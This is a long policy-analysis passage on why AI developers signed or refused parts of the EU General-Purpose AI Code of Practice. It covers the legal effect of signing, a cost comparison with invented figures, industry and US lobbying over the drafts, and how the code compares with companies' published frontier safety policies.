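### How much legal certainty does a signature give?

The Commission's guidelines reserve the presumption of conformity with the Act for harmonised standards, so a developer does not get it by following the code. Lawyers and scholars disagree about the legal effect of signing, and some overstate it. Both *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *Frontier AI Auditing* state that a developer that follows the code gets this presumption, which would make signing very attractive. The law firm UGGC Avocats wrote much the same in an article on Mondaq.

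In April 2025, Ebers expected the Commission to approve the code through an implementing act, and argued that this approval would give signatories a presumption of conformity similar to the one that standards provide. The Commission and the AI Board only assessed the code as adequate, and the 2026 amendment abolished the approval procedure, so Ebers's argument no longer applies to signatories.

A signatory gains certainty about which documents to write and which risks to cover, but that certainty is uneven. In Pinsent Masons' *GPAI models code provides guidance but also leaves questions unanswered*, the lawyers Nils Rauer and Wouter Seinen thought the code left open how providers could meet all their copyright duties. Copyright is also the subject on which developers are most likely to end up in court.

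Other lawyers have emphasised the legal uncertainty of not signing. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* is based on an analysis by the law firm William Fry. Another firm, Perkins Coie, wrote that the code might become a de facto compliance standard, at least for the Commission. If it does, a developer that hasn't signed will still have to answer questions that follow the code's outline.

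If the code is the de facto standard, a company can follow it without signing. It could adopt most of the measures, present them to the AI Office as its alternative adequate means, and omit the few it dislikes. It would then have much of a signatory's certainty about how to comply without making a public promise. It would give up the lighter supervision, the possible discount on a fine and the seat in the discussions. Legal certainty is therefore a weaker reason to sign than the Commission suggests, because much of it comes from the text, which is available to everyone.

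Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler inferred from them that the AI Office expected companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. This is some evidence for Perkins Coie's prediction about supervision.

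It is harder to tell whether signatories have an easier time with the Commission. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the August requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not say which companies received them. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Both companies had signed the whole code, so signing evidently doesn't prevent the Commission from questioning a developer after a safety incident.

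### The comparison as an inequality

A developer that only wants to minimise its expected costs should sign when:

Cₛ + pₛFₛ + L − R < Cₐ + pₐFₐ

The left side is the expected yearly cost of signing (subscript *s*), and the right side is the expected yearly cost of using alternative adequate means (subscript *a*).

- **Cₛ and Cₐ** are the costs of complying on each route, including staff, outside evaluators, extra safeguards and the time it takes to answer the regulator.
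- **pₛ and pₐ** are the probabilities that the Commission fines the company in a given year.
- **Fₛ and Fₐ** are the likely sizes of that fine.
- **L** is the added legal exposure, meaning the expected cost of court cases that the company would avoid, or settle more cheaply, if it hadn't signed.
- **R** is the reputational gain from signing, as measured by its effect on the company's income. It is negative if the signature loses the company more goodwill than it wins.

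Multiplying *p* by *F* gives the expected fine. A cautious company would also count the sales it would lose if the Commission restricted its model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists this power alongside fines. A company that expects to benefit from the seat in the discussions can subtract the value of that benefit from Cₛ.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They describe two companies, each with a worldwide turnover of EUR 40 billion, which makes the maximum fine EUR 1.2 billion. One sells access to closed models and has many European customers. The other publishes the weights of its largest models and is defending several copyright suits.

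| Input (invented; EUR million a year, except probabilities and fines) | Closed models, large EU sales | Open weights, copyright suits |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost if it signs, Cₛ | 30 | 60 |
| Compliance cost if it doesn't, Cₐ | 35 | 45 |
| Yearly chance of a fine if it signs, pₛ | 2% | 4% |
| Yearly chance of a fine if it doesn't, pₐ | 4% | 5% |
| Size of the fine if it signs, Fₛ (EUR million) | 200 | 250 |
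| Size of the fine if it doesn't, Fₐ (EUR million) | 300 | 300 |
| Added legal exposure, L | 3 | 25 |
| Reputational gain, R | 10 | 2 |
| Total cost of signing | 30 + 4 + 3 − 10 = 27 | 60 + 10 + 25 − 2 = 93 |
| Total cost of not signing | 35 + 12 = 47 | 45 + 15 = 60 |

The closed developer saves EUR 20 million a year by signing, and fines account for only 8 million of this. If the Commission never fined anyone, the company would still save 12 million. If there were no reputational gain either, it would still save 2 million, because signing makes its compliance slightly cheaper.

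The open developer saves EUR 33 million a year by refusing. Its compliance cost is higher if it signs because it has to find substitutes for safeguards that it can't apply to copies other people run. If it refuses, it can argue for a narrower compliance programme. The yearly chance of a EUR 300 million fine for refusing would have to rise from 5 to 16 per cent to make signing cheaper. If the company expected the maximum fine, a 4 per cent chance would be enough.

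The chance of a fine is probably low at present. By the AI Office's own account, summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and plans to use its formal powers when discussions prove insufficient. In November 2026, according to Uuk, campaigners were still urging EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, in which the Commission could follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. While the chance of a fine stays low, a developer's choice will depend more on compliance costs, customers and lawsuits than on the maximum fine.

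### Do open weights and copyright suits really tip the balance?

In the invented example, either the exposure to copyright lawsuits or the added compliance cost would be enough to make refusing cheaper for the open developer. Refusing would save it EUR 8 million without the lawsuits, and EUR 18 million if signing added nothing to its compliance cost. Developers' actual choices suggest that both effects are usually smaller than this.

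A developer that releases open-weight models has little reason to sign the Transparency chapter if those models pose no systemic risk, because it is already exempt from the two documentation duties. According to the guidelines reported by PPC Land, a licence doesn't qualify for this exemption if it bans commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of monthly users. Meta's Llama licences have set such a limit at 700 million. An exempt developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

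The exemption doesn't apply above the systemic-risk threshold, where developers of open-weight models face safety commitments they can't fully keep. Mistral signed anyway, so releasing open weights doesn't rule out signing. But Mistral is an imperfect comparison with Meta because it is a European company that sells to European businesses and governments, so its reputational gain from signing was probably much larger than Meta's would have been.

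The evidence on copyright is stronger. PYMNTS (2025) reported that developers had asked the Commission to let them choose which chapters to sign, and that many in the creative industries feared they would leave out the one on copyright. Only xAI left it out. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all signed it while defending copyright suits, though they could have left it out too. Their lawyers must have thought that the added legal exposure was small or that other benefits outweighed it. The added exposure may be small partly because the document most useful to a plaintiff is the public summary of training content, which the Act requires from developers whether or not they sign.

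### What would explain the choices of Meta and xAI?

Because a company can sign chapters separately, the inequality applies to each chapter. xAI's choice then makes sense for two of the three. It would sign the Safety and Security chapter if it expected to do most of that work anyway, since signing would then add little to its costs. It would refuse the Copyright chapter if the commitments restricted how it gathers data or if it put a high value on L. The inequality doesn't explain why xAI refused the Transparency chapter, which adds almost nothing to the risk of a lawsuit. If xAI weighed that chapter the same way, it must have seen a drawback it hasn't disclosed or wanted to be seen opposing that part of the law.

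By the same reasoning, Meta's refusal is harder to explain than the hypothetical open developer's. Open weights could explain why Meta rejected the Safety chapter, and lawsuits could explain why it rejected the Copyright chapter, but neither is a good reason to reject the Transparency chapter.

Meta also faced larger potential fines than most developers. Its revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so the maximum fine of 3 per cent would be about $5 billion. If signing lowered the yearly chance of that fine by one percentage point, it would save Meta about $50 million a year on average.

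Refusing to sign minimised Meta's costs only if Meta expected signing to make little difference to its risk of a fine and R was negative for any signature. A negative R is plausible because Meta was campaigning against Europe's AI rules, and signing even one chapter would have weakened its message.

Other explanations of Meta's refusal fit just as well. Its executives may have disliked the code and refused without calculating anything, and an outsider couldn't tell this apart from a negative R. They may also have hoped for goodwill from the US administration, which had criticised the Commission over the code. That hope can't be the whole explanation, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon dealt with the same administration and signed.

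A company could also delay signing for a year at almost no risk, because the European Commission set no deadline for signing and could not fine anyone before August 2026. If Meta had been waiting for this reason, it should have signed around the time enforcement began, but it had not done so by September 2026.

It is also possible that Google and Amazon simply followed their competitors, without weighing the gains and losses closely. Once OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed, a developer that held back risked looking careless to European customers. The order of the announcements can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because companies that decided independently before the same August date would also have announced within a few weeks of one another.

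## How did companies and governments influence the code before it was signed?

While a code is a draft, a company can ask for changes that would make signing less burdensome. The large developers had more than nine months to do this with the EU code, and had closer contact with its drafters than most other participants did. They got much of what they wanted on discrimination and on some copyright duties, but failed to get outside evaluation removed. The US government took up many of their objections in the last months of drafting.

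### Who took part, and on what terms

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The office's selection criteria included having no financial interests, according to the experts' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

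Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They received 427 submissions in an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

Developers also met the experts in separate workshops. The fullest account of these is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying. The groups drew on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. They found 15 US companies on the invitation list, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was also invited.

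About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops. At the ordinary meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool. Other participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. The organisations could not unmute themselves or comment in writing during the meetings.

The companies thought they were the ones at a disadvantage. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. In *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025), the trade association CCIA similarly said that model providers were the code's primary subjects but made up only 5 per cent of the groups involved. That may be correct, but the number of groups is a poor measure of influence. A company that can argue with a drafter in a small meeting has more influence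 than a charity that can only vote for a question.

Developers know things about training and testing large models that few outsiders do, which was a good reason to hold separate workshops with them but not to keep the discussions secret. The European Commission said in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that it would share the workshop minutes with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never did. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

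Access may have narrowed further towards the end. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The article is an opinion piece and gives no source for this, although Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. According to the groups' own sources, the consultants mostly organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. The groups did not identify a passage in the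 code that the consultants had changed, though someone who summarises hundreds of comments can influence the result.

### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Second draft: a risk that signatories must address | Not among the four risks that signatories must always address | Weaker |
| Training data that others collected | Second draft: copyright "due diligence" | No separate measure | Weaker |
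| Piracy sites | Third draft: "reasonable efforts" to keep crawlers away | Keep crawlers away | Stronger |
| Outside evaluation | Third draft: required before release unless the model is safe enough | Still required, with exceptions | Little change |
| Publishing information about systemic risk | Third draft: required where necessary to assess and mitigate the risk | Summaries required on a similar condition | Little change |

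The clearest case of successful lobbying concerns discrimination. The second draft divided risks into those that developers had to assess and a weaker group of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft asked the drafters to move large-scale illegal discrimination into the weaker group, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that their lobby papers made the request in identical words. The drafters made the change in the third draft.

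Identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, but it doesn't prove that they influenced the drafters. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the drafters reasoned that general-purpose models have many uses their developers don't know about, so responsibility should fall on the companies that build products with them. This argument is reasonable for a recruitment tool, where much depends on how an employer uses it, but weaker for bias that comes from the training data, which only the developer controls. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to object. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission would dilute the rules under American pressure.

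The companies fought hardest over copyright, according to a participant who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory. Google and Microsoft complained that the second draft would "reverse the burden of proof". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, asked for due diligence and opt-outs to be subject to "reasonable efforts". In the third draft, developers using other people's datasets only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about how the data was collected.

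Under the third draft, developers would make reasonable efforts to limit infringing outputs and, except for open-source models, prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service. Corporate Europe Observatory slightly overstated the retreat when it wrote that the reasonable efforts had replaced a ban on infringing uses.

The final code dropped one copyright measure from the third draft and strengthened another. The European Parliamentary Research Service counts six copyright measures in the third draft and five in the final code. The final code leaves out the measure on datasets that developers obtain without crawling the web themselves. The third draft asked developers only to make reasonable efforts to avoid crawling sites that persistently infringe copyright, but the final code bars them from crawling those sites.

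The final code kept its requirement for outside evaluation despite repeated attempts to remove it. The unsigned lobby paper argued that mandatory third-party assessments would expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. In February 2025 a Google executive said that the code's provisions on third-party testing went too far. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that industry bodies were still calling external risk assessments "burdensome" after the third draft. The code makes an exception for developers that can't find qualified assessors, which could matter a great deal while few such assessors exist.

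By the spring of 2025, the companies had less left to remove on public disclosure. The advocacy group CAIDP complained that the third draft required developers to disclose only contact details and left everything more meaningful optional. This is a fair description of the Transparency section, which only encouraged developers to consider publishing their documentation, but it overlooks a separate commitment to publish information about systemic risks where necessary to assess and mitigate them. The final safety chapter has a similar condition for publishing summaries of the Safety and Security Framework and the Model Reports. The public depends heavily on the developer's goodwill because the developer makes the first judgement about what is necessary.

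Outsiders also lost a possible way to assess companies when the experts removed the second draft's performance indicators. The unsigned lobby paper had said the indicators would create perverse incentives. The experts sharpened the reporting commitments instead, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the replacement mainly benefits the regulator.

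### Did the companies' input improve the code?

The experts called the outside feedback "extremely helpful", said it had led to substantial changes, and published reasons for some of those changes. Under the second draft, for example, developers would forecast when their models would reach each tier of risk, and some tiers could depend on outcomes such as widespread economic damage. Commenters pointed out that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes, and under the third draft developers would forecast only capabilities.

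Another change is harder to judge. The second draft would have put risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The experts dropped this because it contradicted the freedom they had given each company to define its own tiers. They could also have resolved the contradiction by limiting that freedom. Without a common scale, an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI's highest tier is stricter than Google's.

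Industry groups welcomed the simplification. On the day the code was published, the German digital association Bitkom said in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the final version was simpler than the first drafts, closer to the text of the law and easier for companies to apply, but Bitkom still warned of heavy bureaucracy.

*Regulating AI Agents* attributes the companies' role to the slowness of the usual standards process, which could not fill in the Act's vague duties in time. Somebody else had to supply the technical detail, and industry was an obvious source. The paper concludes that industry participation shaped the code to a significant extent and that the code leaves developers considerable discretion. Both points are consistent with the drafts, but the discretion was not necessarily a concession, because the experts also wanted a text that would still make sense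 for models nobody had built yet.

### Pressure from Washington

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU told the Commission and several European governments in a letter that they should not adopt the code in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). According to Haeck, the Mission complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act", and its letter closely followed the objections of American technology companies. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter.

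Meta had openly said it would seek this kind of help. In February, Joel Kaplan said that the US administration was prepared to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure officials understood "what we experience", according to *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* by Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli. His remark doesn't show that Meta wrote or requested the letter, and the administration was hostile enough to EU digital rules to need little prompting.

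The letter seems to have had a limited effect on the text. It was a response to the third draft, so it can't have caused the earlier changes on discrimination and datasets. After it arrived, the drafters dropped the remaining measure on datasets, as American companies would have wanted, but they also tightened the rules on crawling and kept outside evaluation. The Commission published the code despite the request not to adopt it as it stood.

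The US government may have had more effect on the timetable. The Commission missed its 2 May deadline amid heavy lobbying by the US government and companies. CCIA blamed the delay on months of debate about proposals outside the Act's scope, and the experts had already said in March that they needed more time for consultation. All three factors may have contributed to the delay.

American companies did not visibly harden their position on the code when the US administration changed. An AI Office official said in May that their attitude seemed the same as before (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

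### The letter asking for a two-year delay

The letter that Kaplan cited when Meta refused the code dates from 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out. In it, the heads of dozens of European companies asked the Commission to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. The request covered general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) names those three companies among the signatories. News outlets counted between 44 and nearly 50 names.

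The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 120 industrial and AI companies. In a passage quoted by Silicon Canals, the coalition argued that a postponement would show investors that Europe was serious about simplifying its rules. Some governments were sympathetic. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Poland had raised the idea of a pause at a ministers' meeting in June and that the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years.

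The code's delay had strengthened their case for a pause. In June the Commission had said it was open to one if the tools for complying with the Act weren't ready in time, and the code was one of those tools. The Commission published the code on 10 July, which removed much of that argument for general-purpose models but left developers only about three weeks to study the final text before their duties began.

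The Commission kept to the timetable, although the 2026 amendment later delayed the high-risk rules, which was part of what the letter's signatories had asked for. The letter is weak evidence of influence over the code, because the code was nearly finished by then.

### Did companies sign because they had shaped the code?

The Commission needed AI companies to sign the code. Haeck wrote that the code would succeed or fail on whether companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed, and one civil society participant said that without them it would be "a joke". A company could therefore gain something by threatening not to sign, even if it planned to. Nemitz and Oueslati thought that the Commission had more power than it was using, since it could give the code legal effect without the companies' agreement.

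Google and Meta used this leverage early in 2025. Google cast doubt on its participation, and Kaplan said that Meta would not sign the code in its current form. Nemitz and Oueslati treat Kaplan's statement as a final refusal made months before the text was ready, but Volpicelli and colleagues reported it as conditional. The third draft then met several of the industry's demands, and in July Google signed the code while Meta refused.

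Having shaped the code was not enough to make a company sign it. Meta refused, even though it was listed for the same workshops as Google, lobbied against the same second draft, and was offered the same final text. The concessions don't seem to have suited Google much better than Meta. Any developer benefits from a shorter list of mandatory risks. Dropping due diligence on datasets probably helped Meta at least as much as its rivals, since Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books.

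xAI's choice doesn't fit the claim well either. It rejected the Copyright chapter, the subject of the hardest lobbying, and signed the Safety and Security chapter, which still contained the outside evaluations that industry had tried to remove.

A weaker, more plausible claim is that the changes made signing less burdensome for everyone, and that some companies that signed in July would have refused the second draft. Google is the most likely example, because it threatened to stay out and later praised the improvements. But the code it signed still required the third-party testing that one of its executives had criticised, so at least one of its public objections was not decisive, and only the companies know which of the others were.

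There is less evidence about what OpenAI and Anthropic asked for. Both were listed for the provider workshops, but the lobby papers that Corporate Europe Observatory describes came from Google, Microsoft, Meta and a business federation. This doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic asked for less, because they may have made their requests in the workshops, and other participants say they never received the minutes.

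## How much of the EU code were developers already doing?

When OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would sign the EU code, both presented it as an extension of work they had already begun. If other signers were in the same position, a signature may only record what a company was already doing. The Safety and Security chapter is the best place to test this explanation, because most large developers had published policies on severe risks before July 2025.

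As written, those policies covered much of the chapter. But Meta's covered about as much as Amazon's and considerably more than xAI's, so existing practice is a poor explanation for who signed.

### What companies had put in writing

The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that twelve companies had published by then. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. In August 2024 it identified nine elements common to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the March edition it looked for the same elements in nine more policies and quoted the relevant passages.

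All twelve companies said they would update their policies. Eleven described security for model weights, and eleven described safeguards for released models, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Only eight said they would or might hold back a release if they lacked adequate safeguards, and only seven said they would or might stop further development in that case. Seven explained how they would avoid underestimating a model in tests, for instance by testing a version without its usual refusals or by giving it extra tools.

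Mistral isn't among the twelve. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists it with the companies that had agreed to publish a policy but had not yet done so.

The next table compares measures from the final chapter in the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) with public documents from before the signing. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Meta, and "most" means at least five of these eight. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) pairs several elements with measures in the code, and the table uses those pairings where they exist. The row on reported tests comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which graded seven companies, including five of these eight, on evidence gathered between 24 March and 24 June 2025.

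| Measure in the final chapter | Large developers whose documents show it | Meta | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety mitigations that suit the model (5.1) | Most: 7 of 8 | Yes | March 2025 |
| Security against theft of the model (6.2) | Most: 7 of 8 | Yes | March 2025 |
| Risk tiers based on the model's capabilities (4.1) | Most: 7 of 8 | Yes | March 2025 |
| No release or further development while risks are unacceptable (4.2) | Most: 6 of 8 for release, 5 of 8 for development | Yes | March 2025 |
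| Tests that bring out a model's full capabilities (Appendix 3.2) | Most: 6 of 8 | Yes | March 2025 |
| Evaluations at points set in advance (1.2) | Most: 6 of 8 | No | March 2025 |
| Model evaluations for each systemic risk (3.2) | Some: 3 of the 5 graded reported substantive tests | No | March to June 2025 |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders (Appendix 3.5) | Some: OpenAI, and Google as an option | No firm promise | March 2025 |
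| Harmful manipulation among the risks covered (Appendix 1.4) | Some: OpenAI only, until April | No | March and April 2025 |
| An unredacted report to the regulator on each model (7.7) | None | No | March 2025 |

The upper rows make the match look closer than it was, because METR counted an element however weakly a company had worded it. Microsoft wrote that it "will pause development and deployment" if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. Google DeepMind wrote only that its response "may involve" putting development and deployment on hold. METR counted both, but Measure 4.2 is closer to Microsoft's version because signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable.

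Measure 4.1 calls for measurable risk tiers. Microsoft described its thresholds as qualitative, and xAI's draft policy gave its thresholds as "X%", with example figures such as 15 per cent.

Other measures fit existing practice closely because they leave the details to the company. Anthropic planned a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Microsoft planned them at least every six months. Measure 1.2 lets signatories choose their own triggers, so all three could have kept their schedules.

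### Where the code asked for more

Companies' policies covered some of the code's four mandatory risks much better than others. In METR's March list, OpenAI's was the only large developer's policy that covered roughly all four: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. OpenAI replaced that policy in April 2025. In METR's December list, the new version's categories were biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with persuasion and radiological and nuclear weapons no longer included. Three months after replacing the policy, OpenAI agreed to sign the code, which required it to address these omitted risks.

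Anthropic's policy also had a gap. METR's March list has no entry for cyberattacks under Anthropic, although the December list, which uses a May 2025 version of the policy, has one. Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks but not loss of control, which Meta's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added.

Before signing, developers were least likely to have practices that involved outsiders. In its March policy, OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations. Anthropic planned a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. Google DeepMind said it might use outside evaluators. The code's requirement for outside evaluation goes further than most of these promises, although it exempts a model similar to one already judged safe. Under the code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations.

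Companies had promised governments much less information than the code requires. Anthropic said it would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its current standard, and Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information about serious unmitigated risks. The code's Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

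Signatories must also report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and serious harm to someone's health within 15. Incident reporting to a regulator isn't one of METR's nine elements.

### Did companies do what their policies described?

A written policy is weak evidence of practice, because a company can publish one before doing any of the work. xAI's draft of February 2025 applied to future models "not currently in development" and said that xAI "intended" to run certain tests before release. METR reasonably counted this as a statement about when xAI would evaluate its models, but the draft doesn't show that xAI had evaluated any.

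The Future of Life Institute looked for evidence of completed work and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Only Anthropic had run a trial with human participants to see whether its model would help someone create a biological threat. The reviewers found that Meta and xAI mostly lacked both these tests and model cards (the documents that describe a model and its test results). Meta had a detailed policy on assessing catastrophic risks but had published little evidence that it was following the policy.

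According to one reviewer, even the three leading companies usually failed to explain how a given test related to the risk in question. The code requires this kind of reasoning, since a Model Report must justify in detail the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

The index has its own weaknesses. Its publisher campaigns on AI risk, and its six reviewers relied mainly on what companies chose to disclose. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor implementation. Meta, for example, said its Frontier AI Framework did not reflect all the evaluations it conducted. Meta may have been testing more than the index recorded, but outsiders had no way to check.

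Conditional promises are another problem, because a company can keep one for years without changing anything it does. Meta said it would stop developing a model if it could not mitigate the risk and the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this commitment "very high-level" and said the same of OpenAI's policy. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that a dangerous model didn't meet the condition if a competitor's model offered the same help.

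Classifying these documents also takes judgement. In its December edition, METR counted Meta's policy as covering the timing of evaluations, which it had not done in March. It listed the policy under the same title with no version number, so it may have reinterpreted an unchanged text. This makes the "No" for Meta on that measure less certain.

### Does the overlap explain who signed?

If a signature mainly recorded existing practice, the companies whose practices overlapped most with the code should have been the most willing to sign. The next table compares the number of elements METR found with the institute's grades.

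| Company | Elements in METR's March list (of 9) | Grade for safety framework | Grade for risk assessment | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | C | C+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | 9 | C | C | Signed |
| Google | 9 | D+ | C− | Signed |
| Microsoft | 9 | Not graded | Not graded | Signed |
| Amazon | 8 | Not graded | Not graded | Signed |
| Meta | 8 | D+ | D | Refused |
| xAI | 5 | D+ | F | Signed |
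| Mistral | 0 (no published policy) | Not graded | Not graded | Signed |

The explanation works fairly well for the first four companies. They had all nine elements in writing, so signing the chapter probably added less to their costs than it would have for a company starting from nothing. The explanation also fits what OpenAI and Anthropic said when they signed.

Existing practice doesn't explain Meta's refusal well. The only element METR found missing from Meta's policy was a schedule for evaluations, which Meta could easily have added. Amazon signed even though its policy lacked a commitment to halt development, a much more demanding promise. Meta could also have signed only the safety and security chapter, as xAI did. That would still have required Meta to cover more risks and accept outside evaluators, but Amazon had to make the same changes.

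xAI and Mistral are the opposite case, since they signed the chapter with less in writing than Meta. xAI received an F for risk assessment, with a score of zero from the reviewers. Its signature can hardly have recorded existing practice, unless xAI was doing a lot of work that it kept from the public. The signature looks more like a promise to start.

Mistral may have been doing unpublished work as well. Some signatories may also have expected the chapter to require little of them, because they had no model above the systemic-risk threshold. Cohere, a smaller developer that also signed, had three of the nine elements in a policy that focused on risks to its business customers.

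Only one of the eight companies refused to sign, so these figures can't show how strongly overlap affects the decision. Still, a company could refuse the chapter when it already had most of it in writing, or sign when it had very little.

The existing practice was also fairly new at some companies. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three companies, and xAI's draft dates from 20 February 2025. Sixteen companies had agreed at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such policies, so some of the practice recorded in the EU code may have resulted from that pledge. The experts drew on company policies when writing the code, but they were circulating drafts from November 2024, so a company that wrote its policy in early 2025 could also have drawn on those drafts.

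The selection effect was clearer in reported testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were publishing substantive tests before they signed, and Meta wasn't. If those three still publish more than Meta in later years, that alone will not show that the code was the cause.

### Why codifying a practice can still constrain a company

A company that already did everything in the chapter would not have to change anything when it signed, but signing could make those practices harder to drop later.

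A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. In 2025, Anthropic's rules required board approval for changes and a public record of them, but Anthropic wrote those rules too. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025 without needing a regulator's agreement.

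A signatory that wanted to stop assessing manipulation would have a harder time:

- The chapter names harmful manipulation as a risk that every signatory must address, so dropping it would break the code.
- Under Measure 1.3, the company must keep a changelog that explains how and why it changed its Framework.
- Under Measure 1.4, it must give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it.
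- At least once every 12 months, it must assess its own adherence to the Framework and give reasons for any departures.

A developer that signed the code could withdraw, but it would then have to show the AI Office by other means that it was managing its models' systemic risks.

In an invented example, a company spends EUR 4 million a year on testing for manipulation and expects that stopping the tests would cost it EUR 1 million in lost goodwill. Without the code, stopping would leave it EUR 3 million better off. If stopping once it has signed would also bring EUR 5 million in expected costs from closer scrutiny and a higher risk of a fine, the company does better to continue. It runs the same tests the day before it signs and the day after, so someone who compared those two days would conclude that the code had no effect, even though the code later kept the company from stopping the tests.

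Signatories' freedom to set their own risk tiers weakens the argument. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a company has to add higher tiers as its models improve. The company could also redraw an existing tier so that a new model falls below it. It would have to justify the change, but the AI Office might accept a poor justification.

Developers could also weaken part of the standard together. The glossary in the AI Office's text defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. If they all stopped using a test, it would no longer count as best practice. However, the chapter usually requires the "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. A test could remain state of the art after every large developer had abandoned it, as long as researchers still considered it the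 best available.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that expert reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a promise to stop development if a system came close to a danger threshold set in advance. Three of the four had signed the EU code, which evidently didn't stop them from rewriting their own policies.

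Those three developers still can't change Measure 4.2, which bars them from proceeding with a model if they have judged its risks unacceptable. The measure helps only if they make that judgement honestly or the AI Office challenges them when they don't. Meta has no equivalent commitment under the code.

Other laws can have a similar effect on companies that refuse the code. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in its December edition, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If Google and Meta both keep a practice they would rather drop, the California law may be the reason.

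## Why does the same developer sign one instrument and refuse another?

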